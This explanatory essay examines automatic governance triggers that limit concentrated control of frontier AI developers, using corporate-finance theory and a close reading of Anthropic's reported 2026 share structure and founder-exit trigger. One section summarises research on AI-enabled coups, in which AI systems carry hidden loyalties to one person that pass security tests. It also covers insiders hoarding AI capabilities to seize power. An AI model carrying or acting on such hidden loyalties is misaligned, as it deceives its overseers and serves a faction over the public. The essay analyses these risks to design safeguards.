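# Automatic governance triggers on concentrated control of frontier AI developers

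## What an automatic control trigger is, and whose control it limits

An automatic control trigger is a rule that changes who governs a company, or stops some of its work, once a measure of ownership or control crosses a set line. The people who write the rule decide in advance what will happen, so nobody has to decide when the line is crossed. Stock exchanges already use a similar rule, which stops trading when prices move past a preset level. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points out that the exchange wrote that rule on a calm day so that nobody has to make the decision in a panic.

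Companies have used control triggers for decades, mostly in contests between founders, investors and takeover bidders. These rules now matter for artificial intelligence because a handful of companies, the frontier AI developers, train the most capable models, and at some of these companies very few people hold most of the votes.

### Shares, votes and the documents that bind a company

A company divides its ownership into shares. An ordinary share gives its holder a claim on the profits and a vote, which shareholders use mainly to elect a board of directors. The board hires and can dismiss the chief executive, and it approves the largest decisions. Shareholders with enough votes can therefore choose the board and, through it, influence who runs the company.

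A trigger can be written into a company's charter, its bylaws or a contract, and the choice determines who can remove it. The charter, or certificate of incorporation, is the company's highest governing document, and changing it usually takes a vote of the board and another of the shareholders. Bylaws cover routine matters such as how to call a meeting or nominate a director, and are easier to amend. If the board can repeal a bylaw on its own, a trigger placed there offers little protection against the board. A contract binds the company to another party, such as an investor or a supplier of computing power, and the company cannot change it without that party's agreement.

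A supervoting share carries more votes than its economic stake would give it. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describes an extreme case at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, where a single share with no claim on profits gives the seven founders 50.1% of the vote on general matters. A sunset is a clause that ends such a special voting right at a specified date, event or ownership level. A staggered board delays a change of control because only some of its seats come up for election each year. Even a newcomer with a majority of the votes needs at least two elections to win a majority of the seats. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* notes that large US companies have mostly abandoned staggered boards this century and now elect every director annually.

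Directors' legal duties also shape how they use their board seats. In Delaware, the legal home of most large US companies, directors are normally expected to put shareholders' returns first when profit and safety conflict, although courts give managers considerable discretion. Directors of a public benefit corporation must instead balance those returns against the interests of affected people and a stated public purpose. *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* (McDonnell and Rozenshtein, 2024) argues that this form is weak on its own because it relies on statements of purpose, directors' duties and disclosure, and a company bent on profit can use the public interest as a pretext.

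They see more promise in a trust, foundation or set of directors with power over a company to protect its mission rather than its investors. One example is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect and remove a majority of the board. Unlike benefit corporation status, which only changes what decision-makers must consider, such a body changes who chooses them.

### The parts of a trigger

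Suppose a software company has 100 million shares. The founder owns 12 million with ten votes each, and the public owns the other 88 million with one vote each. The founder casts 120 million of the 208 million votes, about 58%, with a 12% stake. Under a sunset clause in the charter, the founder's ten-vote shares become one-vote shares if the founder's stake falls below 10% of all shares. The founder then sells 2.1 million shares, which become one-vote shares on sale, and keeps 9.9 million. The founder would still cast about 52% of the votes without the sunset, but casts 9.9% with it.

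| Part of the trigger | In the founder's case |
| --- | --- |
| Quantity measured | The founder's shares as a fraction of all shares |
| Threshold | 10% |
| Detection | The company secretary, who keeps the share register |
| Consequence | Ten-vote shares become one-vote shares |
| Override | Anyone with the power to amend the charter before the sale |
| Reset | None: buying shares back does not restore the votes |

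The override, meaning the power to stop or cancel the effect, is the weak point here. Until the sale, the founder holds 58% of the votes and can probably count on the board's support. Unless the charter requires a separate vote of the other shareholders, the founder can remove the clause before selling. The reset is the condition under which the old arrangement returns. Leaving it out stops the founder from regaining the votes with a quick purchase, but it also makes an accidental crossing of the threshold permanent. That would be much more serious if the trigger halted the company's work.

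Detecting that a trigger's threshold has been crossed requires a rule for deciding whose shares count as whose, because people hold shares through trusts, funds and relatives. US law uses the concept of beneficial ownership. *Schedules 13D and 13G*, a guide from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, defines a beneficial owner as anyone who directly or indirectly shares the power to vote or sell a share. A person or group that passes 5% of a class of a company's registered voting shares must disclose the stake within five days of the purchase on Schedule 13D, or on the shorter Schedule 13G if they qualify. The 5% rule has a measure and a threshold, but it is not a control trigger because its only consequence is a filing. That filing can help someone detect that a trigger's threshold has been crossed. The rule doesn't cover a developer with no registered shares,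 which has to rely on its own records.

According to Anthropic's listing documents, for example, chief executive Dario Amodei held 240,637,980 shares before the offering, counting options and stock units. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports a beneficial total of 245,259,100, which includes 4,621,120 shares that charitable funds own but Amodei has an irrevocable right to vote.

Amodei holds about 3.6% of the main class of shares, and each of the other six founders holds about as much. None of the seven reaches 5% alone, but together they hold about a quarter of the class. A trigger therefore needs a rule on acting in concert, which treats coordinated holders as one. Otherwise, allies can avoid the trigger by each staying just below the threshold. Jenner & Block's *SEC Amends Schedules 13D and 13G Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rules* describes the US disclosure test as whether two or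 more persons act as a group to acquire, hold or dispose of a company's securities.

A share register also doesn't show cash-settled derivatives, which pay their holders according to the share price without delivering any shares. Under guidance the SEC issued with a 2023 rule, holders of these contracts can still count as beneficial owners. The cases Jenner & Block lists include contracts that give the holder power over votes or sales, and contracts that are part of a scheme to evade the reporting rules.

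### Three dangers that call for different rules

The simplest danger is that an outsider, such as a rival company or a state-backed fund, buys enough shares to control the vote. The usual defence is a poison pill, a plan that dilutes any buyer whose stake passes a set threshold without the board's consent. The founder's sunset in the example above does nothing to stop such a buyer and even helps, because it dissolves the block of votes that could have outvoted the buyer. Under Anthropic's filing, according to KSL, the board will divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms once most of the founders have gone and their special stock with them.

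Insiders can also consolidate control they already have. *Who Will Control AI?* (Renta, 2025), written for the advocacy group Americans for Financial Reform, puts Mark Zuckerberg's voting power at Meta above 60%. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* contrasts SpaceX, whose stock-market listing concentrated power in Elon Musk's hands, with Anthropic, whose plan spreads it over seven people. But control can become more concentrated within a group without anyone buying shares. A majority of Anthropic's seven founders directs their joint 50.1%, so an alliance of four could control the whole block. This would not trigger a poison pill, because no shareholding would change.

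Some defences against outsiders make this second problem worse. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, drawing on CNBC's reporting, says Anthropic's prospectus warns that the founders' votes could obstruct an unwanted merger, a tender offer or an attempt to remove directors. Those votes also limit what all other investors can do about the founders.

Someone may also capture or dissolve the guardian body. Share counts are a poor way to detect this, because a trust whose trustees have all been replaced by people friendly to the chief executive still holds the same share. Anthropic has provided for one version of the problem. KSL reports that if someone with no commitment to the mission obtained the trust's special stock, directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. That protection is weak if McDonnell and Rozenshtein are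 right that such provisions achieve little by themselves.

Someone could also gain control by rewriting a developer's governing documents. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an analysis of the company's charter before the 2026 listing plans, found that an amendment to modify the trust required the approval of at least 75% of the board and a specified vote of stockholders. The analysis was less reassuring about the trust agreement, a separate document that might offer a way around the charter. A trigger meant to protect a guardian body would have to measure something other than shareholdings, such as how many trustees have left within a year or who appointed their successors.

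### Why control of an AI developer may be different

Many companies have a dominant founder, and when things go badly, the other shareholders bear much of the loss. McDonnell and Rozenshtein argue that AI is different because the worst outcomes would fall on people who own no shares and have no vote. A second argument concerns political power rather than safety, specifically what a small group could do with an AI system that worked as intended.

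Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out that second argument in *AI-Enabled Coups*, which the research organisation Forethought published in April 2025. They start from the fact that anyone who wants to seize a state needs soldiers to obey and officials to keep working, and that those people can refuse, leak or resign. AI that could do their jobs equally well would remove that need. A head of government or a military commander could replace personnel with AI systems loyal to one person. The head of an AI project could build secret loyalties into systems that pass security tests and that an army then deploys. Or a few insiders could keep for themselves the strongest AI capabilities in weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and use them to gain power until a coup became feasible.

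Secret loyalties and exclusive access can both begin inside a developer, because whoever controls the company can influence how it trains its models and who gets to use them. Power gained this way might also last. *Extreme power concentration*, an article from the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, argues that once AI does the economic and military work, people have no labour to withhold, so strikes and uprisings lose their force. Hadshar also wrote this article, so it extends the Forethought case but doesn't independently support it.

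The main objection is that AI may never give one group so large an advantage. 80,000 Hours acknowledges several reasons it might not. Capabilities such as persuasion may have a low ceiling, and the feedback loop in which AI improves AI may be weak, in which case no developer would keep a big lead. Voters, the press and people who already hold power would also resist a newcomer if they could see what was happening. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor add a point about timing in *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish between the invention of a technology, its conversion into useful tools and its diffusion through society. According to a review in Jotwell, they counted most advances in generative AI up to then as invention, with diffusion a distant goal.

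This objection is strongest against the scenario in which AI replaces an army or a civil service, because slow institutions would have to buy the systems and trust them. It is weaker when applied to a developer, which can use a new model as soon as it exists. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that AI already does a growing part of the work of building AI.

Employees also do not always restrain the person at the top. At OpenAI in November 2023, the staff's freedom to leave weakened the nonprofit board rather than the chief executive, Sam Altman. After the board dismissed Altman, Microsoft hired him within days, and McDonnell and Rozenshtein have no doubt that many leading researchers would have followed. Altman returned to OpenAI within a week, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

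The Forethought argument implies that a control trigger would have to activate while the developer still needs its staff. A trigger acts without a new decision, but people still have to carry out its effect. A secretary records the new votes, a court enforces them, and engineers take instructions from the new board. If AI could replace the engineers, a leader who had lost the vote might keep running the company anyway. It also matters who gains the power that a trigger takes away. 80,000 Hours warns that more government oversight of AI companies could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so.

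### Shifting votes and stopping work

A control trigger can move votes or board seats, or it can impose a halt, which forces a developer to stop some or all of its work, such as training new models or serving existing ones. It differs from a capability trigger, which fires when a model passes a test of what it can do, regardless of who owns the developer, and from a profit limit, such as OpenAI's cap on its investors' returns, which restricts what investors earn without affecting their votes.

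Accounts of Anthropic's 2026 filing by NDTV Profit, KSL and UA.News describe rules that move votes and seats, but mention no halt clause tied to ownership. The shares meant for business partners have almost no votes, and generally convert into ordinary voting shares when an unaffiliated party acquires them. These accounts are press summaries of one company's long legal document, and they do not show what other developers' charters and investor contracts contain. More broadly, Rosenbacke and colleagues judge that an outsider can ask, warn or publish at most laboratories, but "cannot stop anything".

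## Theory: when a rule should act without anyone deciding

Economists worked out when control of a company should change hands automatically long before anyone suggested it for an AI developer. The standard model comes from Aghion and Bolton's *An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting* (1992). In it, an entrepreneur with a project but no money seeks funding from an investor who wants only a financial return. The entrepreneur also gets a private benefit from the project that the investor cannot share, such as reputation or the satisfaction of running it. The two can't foresee every decision the project will need, so they agree on who will decide. They can tie that right to a signal that a court could check, such as earnings, so that the entrepreneur stays in charge if the signal is good and the investor takes over if it is bad.

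*Financial Contracting* (Hart, 2001) uses the decision whether to close a project to show why neither the entrepreneur nor the investor should always be in charge. The entrepreneur owns 10% of the cash flows and gets a private benefit worth $100 from carrying on. If closing would save $200, the two together would be better off closing. An investor in charge would close, but an entrepreneur in charge would carry on, because 10% of the saving is only $20. If closing would save only $80, they would be better off carrying on. The entrepreneur would do so, but the investor would still close because she gets none of the $100.

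If the two situations are equally likely, the joint gains compared with always carrying on are as follows.

| Who decides | Closing saves $200 | Closing saves $80 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entrepreneur always | Carries on: $0 | Carries on: $0 | $0 |
| Investor always | Closes: +$100 | Closes: −$20 | +$40 |
| Control follows a perfect signal | Investor closes: +$100 | Entrepreneur carries on: $0 | +$50 |

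Real signals are sometimes wrong. If the signal is right with probability s, the average gain is 50s − 10(1 − s), or 60s − 10 dollars. That beats permanent investor control only when s is above five in six, about 83%. In *Financial Contracting*, a set of Wharton lecture notes with the same title as Hart's survey, Goldstein makes the general point that when nobody can verify the true state of the project, contingent control comes close to the best outcome if the signal tracks that state closely.

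Vauhkonen (2002), in *An incomplete contracts approach to financial contracting*, showed that Aghion and Bolton's main finding holds only under an additional condition. Yerramilli (2011) later presented a model in which only two arrangements could be optimal: full investor control, and a rule under which the manager keeps control only after good performance. Venture capital contracts often contain rules of the second type.

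Ownership differs from earnings as a trigger because the person being restrained can usually choose whether to cross the threshold. Hart notes a mild version of this problem in the original model, where an entrepreneur who expected to lose the job after good results might waste money to make the results look bad. A 25% stake is poor evidence of how its holder would run a company. The threshold is more useful as a deterrent, since a holder who knows what the next purchase will trigger can decide not to make it.

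The two parties can also bargain around the rule. Hart points out that when closing saves $200 and the entrepreneur is in charge, the investor could offer the entrepreneur between $80 and $180 to close, and both would gain. Such bargaining corrects mistakes when everyone affected takes part. But the people who would suffer most from misuse of a frontier AI developer don't take part, so a founder and an investor could both profit by bargaining away a rule that protects outsiders.

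### Comparing a rule with a human decider

The main argument for automatic action is that people give way under pressure, sometimes for good reasons. In *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (2026), Gad Weiss, a legal scholar at New York University, imagines a startup whose guardian body cares only about society's interests. The startup's product would be worth 5 to society if released now and 15 with an extra safety feature. The investor threatens to cut off funding, which would kill the company, unless the product comes out immediately. The guardian body gives in because 5 is better than nothing, and society gets 10 less than it could have.

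If a rule took this decision away from the guardian body, the threat could no longer influence it, and the investor would have to choose between a slower, safer product and no product. If the safer product still made money, the investor would probably pay for it and society would get the full 15. If it didn't, the company would close and society would get nothing instead of 5. Commitment can therefore leave society worse off, and Weiss warns that managers determined to minimise risk above all else would themselves harm society's interests.

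Removing the decision also leaves nobody to lobby, threaten or replace over it. At OpenAI in 2023, staff and investors could press for Altman's return because the board could change its mind. With an automatic rule, the pressure would shift to whoever keeps the share register or decides whether two shareholders are acting in concert.

The first objection to automatic triggers is that they can fire when nobody has sought control. Suppose a passive fund holds 24 million of a company's 100 million voting shares, and the company buys back and cancels 5 million shares belonging to others. The fund now holds 25.3% without having bought anything, which would set off a trigger at 25%. Share counts are also a crude measure of control, since an index fund with 26% may have no interest in running the company, while a founder with 10% may face no opposition on the board. Opponents can also exploit the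 rule. If crossing the threshold halts a developer's work, a rival could cross it on purpose, or persuade a court that several friendly investors had acted as a group.

These considerations fit into one inequality. Automatic action is better than leaving the matter to a human decider when

p × L > q × C

with all four terms covering the same period, say ten years.

| Term | Meaning | Example | What is known for frontier AI developers |
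| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| p | Chance that someone gains dangerous control and the decider fails to stop it | 1% | Very little, since a takeover of this kind has no precedent |
| L | Loss if that happens | $100 billion | Almost nothing, and money may be the wrong unit |
| q | Chance that the rule fires when there is no danger | 5% | A company could estimate it from its own share records |
| C | Cost of a false firing | $2 billion | Partly calculable from idle chips and lost sales, but the cost of falling behind rivals is unclear |

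The 1% in the example combines a 2% chance that a dangerous concentration arises with a 50% chance that the decider then fails. The left side is $1 billion and the right side is $100 million, so the rule is better by a wide margin. This assumes that the rule catches every case the decider misses. If holders evade it nine times in ten, the left side falls to $100 million and the advantage disappears. The example also assumes that the decider never raises a false alarm, which favours the decider.

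Because p and L are the least certain terms, someone can get almost any answer by choosing their values. The inequality is more useful for comparing consequences. Suppose the left side were only $10 million. A halt costing $2 billion would then be worth having only if the chance of a false firing were below 0.5%, while for a temporary shift of votes costing $20 million the limit would be 50%. Cheap, reversible consequences can therefore make sense under assumptions that would rule out a halt, and a drafter who wants both should set a much higher threshold for the halt.

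### Near misses, drifting proxies and market prices

Any published threshold gives holders a reason to stop just short of it, as ByteDance did with its 19.9% stake in TikTok's US business under a 20% legal limit. Stopping short can mean the rule has worked. The rule has failed only if the permitted stake already gives its holder control, which depends on how many other shareholders vote. If only 60% of the other votes are cast, a holder with 24.9% casts about 36% of the total. Drafters can respond by counting allies' stakes together and by making the consequences grow gradually, so that no single share makes a large difference.

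Voting power is also a proxy for whether someone can direct the company, which is harder to measure. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, describes how legal rules fail when a proxy stops serving its purpose. One of its examples is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which barred the United States and the Soviet Union from placing nuclear weapons in orbit. The Soviet Union then planned a system that would send missiles along an orbital path and bring them down before they completed a full circle. Under the article's interpretation of the treaty, the ban did not cover these missiles because they were never "in orbit". The Soviet Union agreed to a better-drafted prohibition in 1979.

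Proxies can also be too broad. Read literally, the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act made it a crime to share a password with a partner, and courts eventually narrowed it. A control trigger could both fire on a harmless fund and miss a supplier whose computing power the developer can't replace.

There is still a good case for crude rules. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour forbids some safe driving and permits some dangerous driving, but drivers can follow it and police can enforce it far more easily than an instruction to drive safely. The Institute's article accepts this, and recommends that drafters state a rule's purpose in its text, use fewer proxies and review the rule often. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) similarly advises regulators to use technical proxies sparingly and consider alternatives. This advice matters most for a halt, because a ban on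 "training runs" needs a definition of a training run, and any definition based on the amount of computing will become outdated.

Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (2026) argues that replacing each failing measure with a better one is not enough. Measures degrade because people optimise against them, so an oversight system needs a way to notice when its own are failing. A guardian body could test a control trigger each year by comparing the share register with a record of whose wishes prevailed in the company's largest decisions. If a holder with 8% of the shares kept prevailing, the trigger's ownership threshold would not be measuring control.

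A trigger could instead use a market price, for example by moving votes to another body when the company's shares fall below a set value. The closest well-studied case is contingent capital, bank debt that turns into shares when the bank is in trouble. *On the Design of Contingent Capital with a Market Trigger* (Sundaresan and Wang, 2015) examines versions in which the market price sets off the conversion. The difficulty is that this price itself depends on whether traders expect a conversion.

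Suppose a bank has 10 shares and is worth $100 after its ordinary debts. It also owes $30 of contingent debt, which turns into 10 new shares if the share price falls below $6. If traders expect no conversion, the shares are worth $70 in total, or $7 each, and no conversion happens. If traders expect a conversion, the $100 is divided among 20 shares, the price is $5, and the conversion happens. Both expectations are therefore self-fulfilling. With other terms, there may be no consistent price. If the debt turned into only one new share and the bank were worth $85, the share price would be $5.50 without a conversion, which is below the $6 trigger, but about $7.73 with one, which is above it.

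Sundaresan and Wang concluded that the bank's shares have a single equilibrium price only if nobody expects conversion to transfer value between shareholders and debtholders. That would rule out using conversion to punish managers for taking excessive risks. Pennacchi and Tchistyi (2019), in *On Equilibrium When Contingent Capital Has a Market Trigger*, found an error that invalidates the theorem behind this conclusion. The pricing condition has to hold only at the moment of conversion, and a unique price can exist even when conversion takes value from shareholders. Their result applies to a market with continuous trading and random changes in the bank's value. Several prices remain possible in simpler models without continuous trading, like the one with prices of $7 and $5.

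The correction makes price triggers more defensible for a listed company. Shares in an unlisted developer are sold only occasionally, which is closer to the simple example, so a price trigger there could still fire because people expected it to. A trigger based on vote counts mostly avoids this circularity.

### Who can amend the rule

Regular review keeps a trigger up to date, but anyone who can update it can also weaken it. A trigger restrains a powerful holder only as long as the people who could jointly amend it don't act together to weaken it.

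A high voting requirement can give a false sense of safety, because the number of independent consents matters more than the percentage. Suppose an amendment needs 75% of the votes, a group of founders holds 50.1%, and two business partners hold 15% and 10%. The founders then need only the two partners' consent to reach 75.1%. They would find that majority much harder to assemble if thousands of unconnected investors held the partners' 25%. Weiss describes an arrangement of this type at Anthropic, where a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the Long-Term Benefit Trust and its powers without the trustees' agreement.

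A holder strong enough to set off a trigger may, like the founder with the sunset clause, already have most of the votes needed to repeal it. One remedy is to give a veto over amendments to a body that owns no shares and would gain nothing from repeal. Another is to delay amendments, say by a year, so that a founder could not remove the rule one day and cross the threshold the next. Neither remedy helps if the founder chooses the members of the body with the veto, or if everyone whose consent the rule requires expects to profit from dropping it. Hart's investor does nothing improper by paying for closure, and the same might be true of a founder who offers shareholders a higher price in return for an amendment.

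### The objection that votes are the wrong target

Weiss more broadly doubts arrangements that give formal control to people without a financial stake. An AI startup depends on cash, computing power and scarce staff, and whoever supplies them can influence it without a board seat. Venture capital investors release money in stages partly because a company that will soon run out has to listen to them. Weiss suggests asking which participant is most indispensable to the company's survival. On this view, a trigger that moves votes from a founder to a guardian body may change little if the founder is the reason investors and engineers stay.

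*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, reaches a similar conclusion through a different argument. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined the term "amoral drift" for the way public companies shed their social commitments. Small shareholders will sell to a ruthless bidder even if they dislike it, because one person's shares won't affect the outcome, and boards that fear such bids become ruthless themselves to prevent them. According to the chapter, OpenAI and Anthropic protected themselves against shareholders, but the greater danger came from "superstakeholders", the employees and suppliers who own valuable stakes and also provide something essential to the company. OpenAI's valuation in employee share sales rose from $29 billion to $80 billion in about a year, so its staff had a lot to lose when the board fired Altman. Altman once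 told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would stop if Microsoft cut off its servers.

There are good replies to the stronger claim that drift is close to inevitable. The chapter acknowledges that its account of OpenAI's board is speculative. Staff can also resist drift. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, reportedly because they thought it was drifting from its mission. Formal control also seems to have mattered in OpenAI's restructuring. Weiss recounts that the company first proposed to replace the nonprofit's control with a large shareholding, but in May 2025, after weeks of public criticism and internal debate, it kept the nonprofit in control, at least to some extent. It is hard to see why the two sides would have fought over votes and board seats if these had no real effect.

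Weiss himself takes a more moderate position, accepting that formal control matters and calling these structures fragile rather than faulty. He also notes that investors who can't control a company's sale or its management may demand a lower share price or invest elsewhere. That objection is strongest for an ordinary startup. Frontier AI developers have raised money on unusual terms because investors were eager to invest, although Weiss observes that OpenAI's investors pressed harder for changes as its need for capital grew.

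The main design question for a control trigger is what to measure. A trigger based on vote counts will detect a buyer who accumulates shares or a founder who consolidates them, but no percentage threshold will make it detect Microsoft's control over OpenAI's servers or a workforce's threat to leave.

### Published suggestions and a sample clause

No published proposal appears to set out a complete ownership trigger for an AI developer, with a threshold, a method of detection, a consequence, an override and a reset, but there are partial ideas. In an online discussion of Anthropic's trust, one commenter worried that a few large investors might be able to overrule the trustees, and suggested weighting each shareholder's votes by the logarithm or square root of the number of shares. Under the square-root version, a holder of a million shares would have 1,000 votes, but could get 10,000 by splitting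 the stake among 100 shell companies with 10,000 shares each. The commenter recognized this loophole and suggested that shares might lose their votes when they leave their original owner.

That rule would stop a raider from buying votes, but it would also strengthen insiders who don't sell. If founders hold 20 of 100 votes and the other holders sell half of their 80, only 60 votes remain and the founders' part of the vote rises from 20% to 33%. The commenter also thought the rule might cause problems if Anthropic wanted to list its shares.

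*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* discusses another partial model, a type of cheap debt called "flexible low yield paper" that turns into shares if the founders abandon the company's mission. Conversion would dilute the existing owners, so they would have a reason not to push the founders to abandon the mission. But the trigger is conduct rather than ownership, and somebody would have to judge when it had been met. The main risk raised in the chapter is that few investors would buy the debt.

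The clause below is an illustration of how the pieces could fit together. It applies to any one holder or group acting in concert.

| Votes held | Consequence | Reset |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Above 25% | The company counts the group's votes beyond 25% in the same proportions as the votes of all other holders | The group falls back to 25% |
| Above 40% | The guardian body names a majority of the board | The group falls back to 40% and the next annual election has passed |
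| Above 50%, without the guardian body's prior consent | The developer starts no new training runs | Independent reviewers finish their report, or 60 days pass, whichever comes first |

Under the first step, a group that passes 25% does not suddenly lose voting power, because its share of the votes stays at 25%. Suppose everyone votes and a fraction x of the other holders' votes supports the group's proposal. The proposal gets 25 + 75x percent of the votes, so it passes when x is more than one third, whether the group holds 26% or 60%. Without the clause, a group with 45% would need only about 9% of the other holders' votes, and a group with a majority would need none. The drafters have to measure the thresholds by the votes a group holds before this adjustment. Otherwise no group would ever count as having more than 25%, and the second and third steps could never take effect.

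The clause would be hard to introduce at a company that already has a dominant holder. NDTV Profit reported, for example, that a special share gives Anthropic's seven founders 50.1% of the vote on general matters, however few ordinary shares they own. Those votes would set off the first two steps on the day of adoption, and the third unless the trust had consented. The founders would have to vote for a rule that immediately took away their control. The clause would be much easier to adopt when a company is new, or when its founders need something from the people who want the clause.

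*Financial contracts and contingent control rights* (Vauhkonen, 2003) is a theoretical precedent for moving control in stages. Vauhkonen adds a middle step to the Aghion-Bolton model, in which the entrepreneur and investor share control after a mediocre signal and, in effect, toss a coin if they disagree. This can work better than a single switch when the project needs an intermediate amount of outside money. His reason for the middle step is financial, so the model supports the clause's use of stages but not its percentages or its application to public safety.

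The second step depends on the guardian body's knowledge and independence. Weiss points out that outsiders without a stake may reduce the harm that decision-makers cause through conflicts of interest while increasing the harm they cause through ignorance. Trustees who seldom see the company's research might appoint directors who misjudge its risks. If a founder had already filled the guardian body with friends, this step would give the founder control of the board.

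The third step is the most disruptive, so it has the highest threshold, a time limit and a narrow scope. Existing models and training runs already under way can continue. A buyer could therefore have the company start a large run the day before the purchase. A buyer could also wait out the 60 days, so the halt gives reviewers, courts and the new board time to act but does not itself take control away from anyone. A rival could also buy a majority of the developer in order to stop its work. The guardian body could have the power to lift the halt early in such a case, but a buyer who wanted the halt lifted could then pressure that body.

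## Anthropic's governing documents: founder votes, the trust and what ends them

A control trigger took effect when Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. It cancels the founders' 50.1% of the vote after the number of eligible founders falls below three. The trigger depends on this number, whereas poison pills and ownership caps depend on the size of a shareholding.

The founders' majority was a late addition. A deal lawyer compared Anthropic's seven published drafts in Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) and found no founder share of the vote in the first. That draft left control with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board. A later draft gave the founders a majority of the general shareholder vote.

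### Five classes of stock

The cover page of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October, lists five classes of stock.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic rights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors and the founders | One per share | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |
| F | Founder LLC, a company whose members are the seven founders | 50.1% of the total on general matters | None |
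| N | Strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | None |

Class N has a small control trigger, under which its shares generally become Class A shares and gain votes when a partner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. If Class A has 5 billion votes and a partner sells 500 million Class N shares to a pension fund, Class A then has 5.5 billion votes and the fund has 9.1% of them, although the partner had none. The rule keeps votes away from companies that do business with Anthropic without making their shares worth less to a buyer.

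The change is permanent, because Class A shares don't convert into anything else. A partner that sold its Class N shares and later bought the same number of Class A shares would gain votes, unless the charter or a contract prevents this. If "unaffiliated" is defined loosely, a partner could also sell to a friendly fund and tell it how to vote. Even without votes, suppliers can influence Anthropic, as Google can through its financing.

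### A majority that new shares cannot dilute

The founders' percentage stays fixed because the number of Class F votes changes. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, an account of the final prospectus, the company sets the weight of the Class F share on the date that determines who can vote. If all the other shares have V votes, Class F has

F = V × 50.1 / 49.9

votes, or about 1.004V. F is then 50.1% of the total, F + V, whatever the value of V.

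When the other shares have 5 billion votes, Class F has about 5.02 billion. If Anthropic issues another billion Class A shares, Class F rises to about 6.02 billion. If Class F had a fixed 5.02 billion votes, its share of the total would fall to 45.6% and the founders would lose their majority.

The 50.1% is a fraction of all the votes holders could cast. Some investors never vote, so the founders will have a larger fraction of the votes actually cast. If holders cast only 60% of the Class A votes, Class F has about 63% of the votes cast. The founders also own about a quarter of Class A, counting options, and each can vote those shares independently of Founder LLC. If they exercised the options and all voted the same way, they would have a little over 60% of the votes even at full turnout.

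### How the founders direct the Class F votes

The members of Founder LLC are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes that Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not a member and has no part in the 50.1%. Each member has one vote, however many shares they own, so Dario Amodei normally needs three other members to vote with him.

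Some decisions need more than a majority of the founders, though Libnanews doesn't list them. The extra protection from a higher threshold would weaken as the group shrank. For example, a two-thirds rule would require five of seven founders but only two of three, which is the same as a simple majority.

If a majority of the founders can't agree, the Class F votes generally split in the same proportion as the Class A votes, as long as enough Class A holders take part. For example, if 70% of the Class A votes favour a proposal, 70% of the Class F votes also go to it, and it passes. Public investors can then decide the result, although the founders' own Class A shares still count.

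Seven founders who all vote yes or no can't split evenly, so a deadlock would need at least one abstention. An even number of founders could deadlock much more easily. The table below uses the rule described in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), that a decision requires a majority of the continuing founders.

| Founders remaining | Number who can direct Class F | Number who can force a deadlock | Exit trigger |
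| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 4 | 4 | Inactive |
| 6 | 4 | 3 | Inactive |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | Inactive |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | Inactive |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | Inactive |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | Countdown running |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Countdown running |

### The founder-exit trigger

Libnanews describes a countdown with two stages and notes that the prospectus attaches conditions. Suppose a fifth founder leaves on 1 January 2030 and only two remain. If the number stays below three for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day period begins on 1 April. When it ends, around 25 June 2031, the company takes back the Class F share without paying for it. The two stages last 540 days in total, or almost 18 months.

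The founders have a limited chance to stop this. The 90 days must be consecutive, so if a third founder became eligible after 80 days, the count would have to start again. Libnanews mentions no similar way to cancel the process once the 450 days have begun, or to restore the founders' votes after the repurchase.

The trigger depends on who counts as an eligible founder. If the test is employment at Anthropic, a departed founder could stop the count by returning for one day in every 90, unless the definition excludes brief returns. The board could also set off the trigger by dismissing founders. The registration statement describes the seven only as the initial members of Founder LLC, which leaves open whether others could join. New members would weaken the trigger if they counted towards the minimum of three.

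Once the Class F share is gone, Class A shareholders decide general shareholder matters and elect the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. A fund with 10% of the Class A votes would go from 4.99% of the total vote to 10% without buying any shares. The long countdown would also give a bidder time to build a large stake before Class A votes became decisive.

This may be why the founders' departure also triggers the staggered board that a Reuters report in The Standard describes. The seven seats are split into groups of three, two and two, so a bidder could win at most three in one election. This delay in winning a majority matters mainly if the trust has also lost its Class T stock. While the trust keeps that stock, it elects four of the seven directors, so even a bidder with every Class A vote would have only a minority of the board.

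Other events can end the founders' majority, including the dissolution of Founder LLC, but Legal 500 notes that no clause ends it on a fixed date. Three founders could therefore keep it for 30 years if they stayed that long.

The founders might also try to remove the exit trigger before it takes effect. They control the shareholder vote that an amendment would normally need, but not the board vote. The directors elected by the trust would be the main obstacle. As long as those directors hold a board majority and are willing to oppose the founders, the exit trigger is better protected than a sunset clause at a company whose founder also controls the board.

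### Whether the trigger limits concentration

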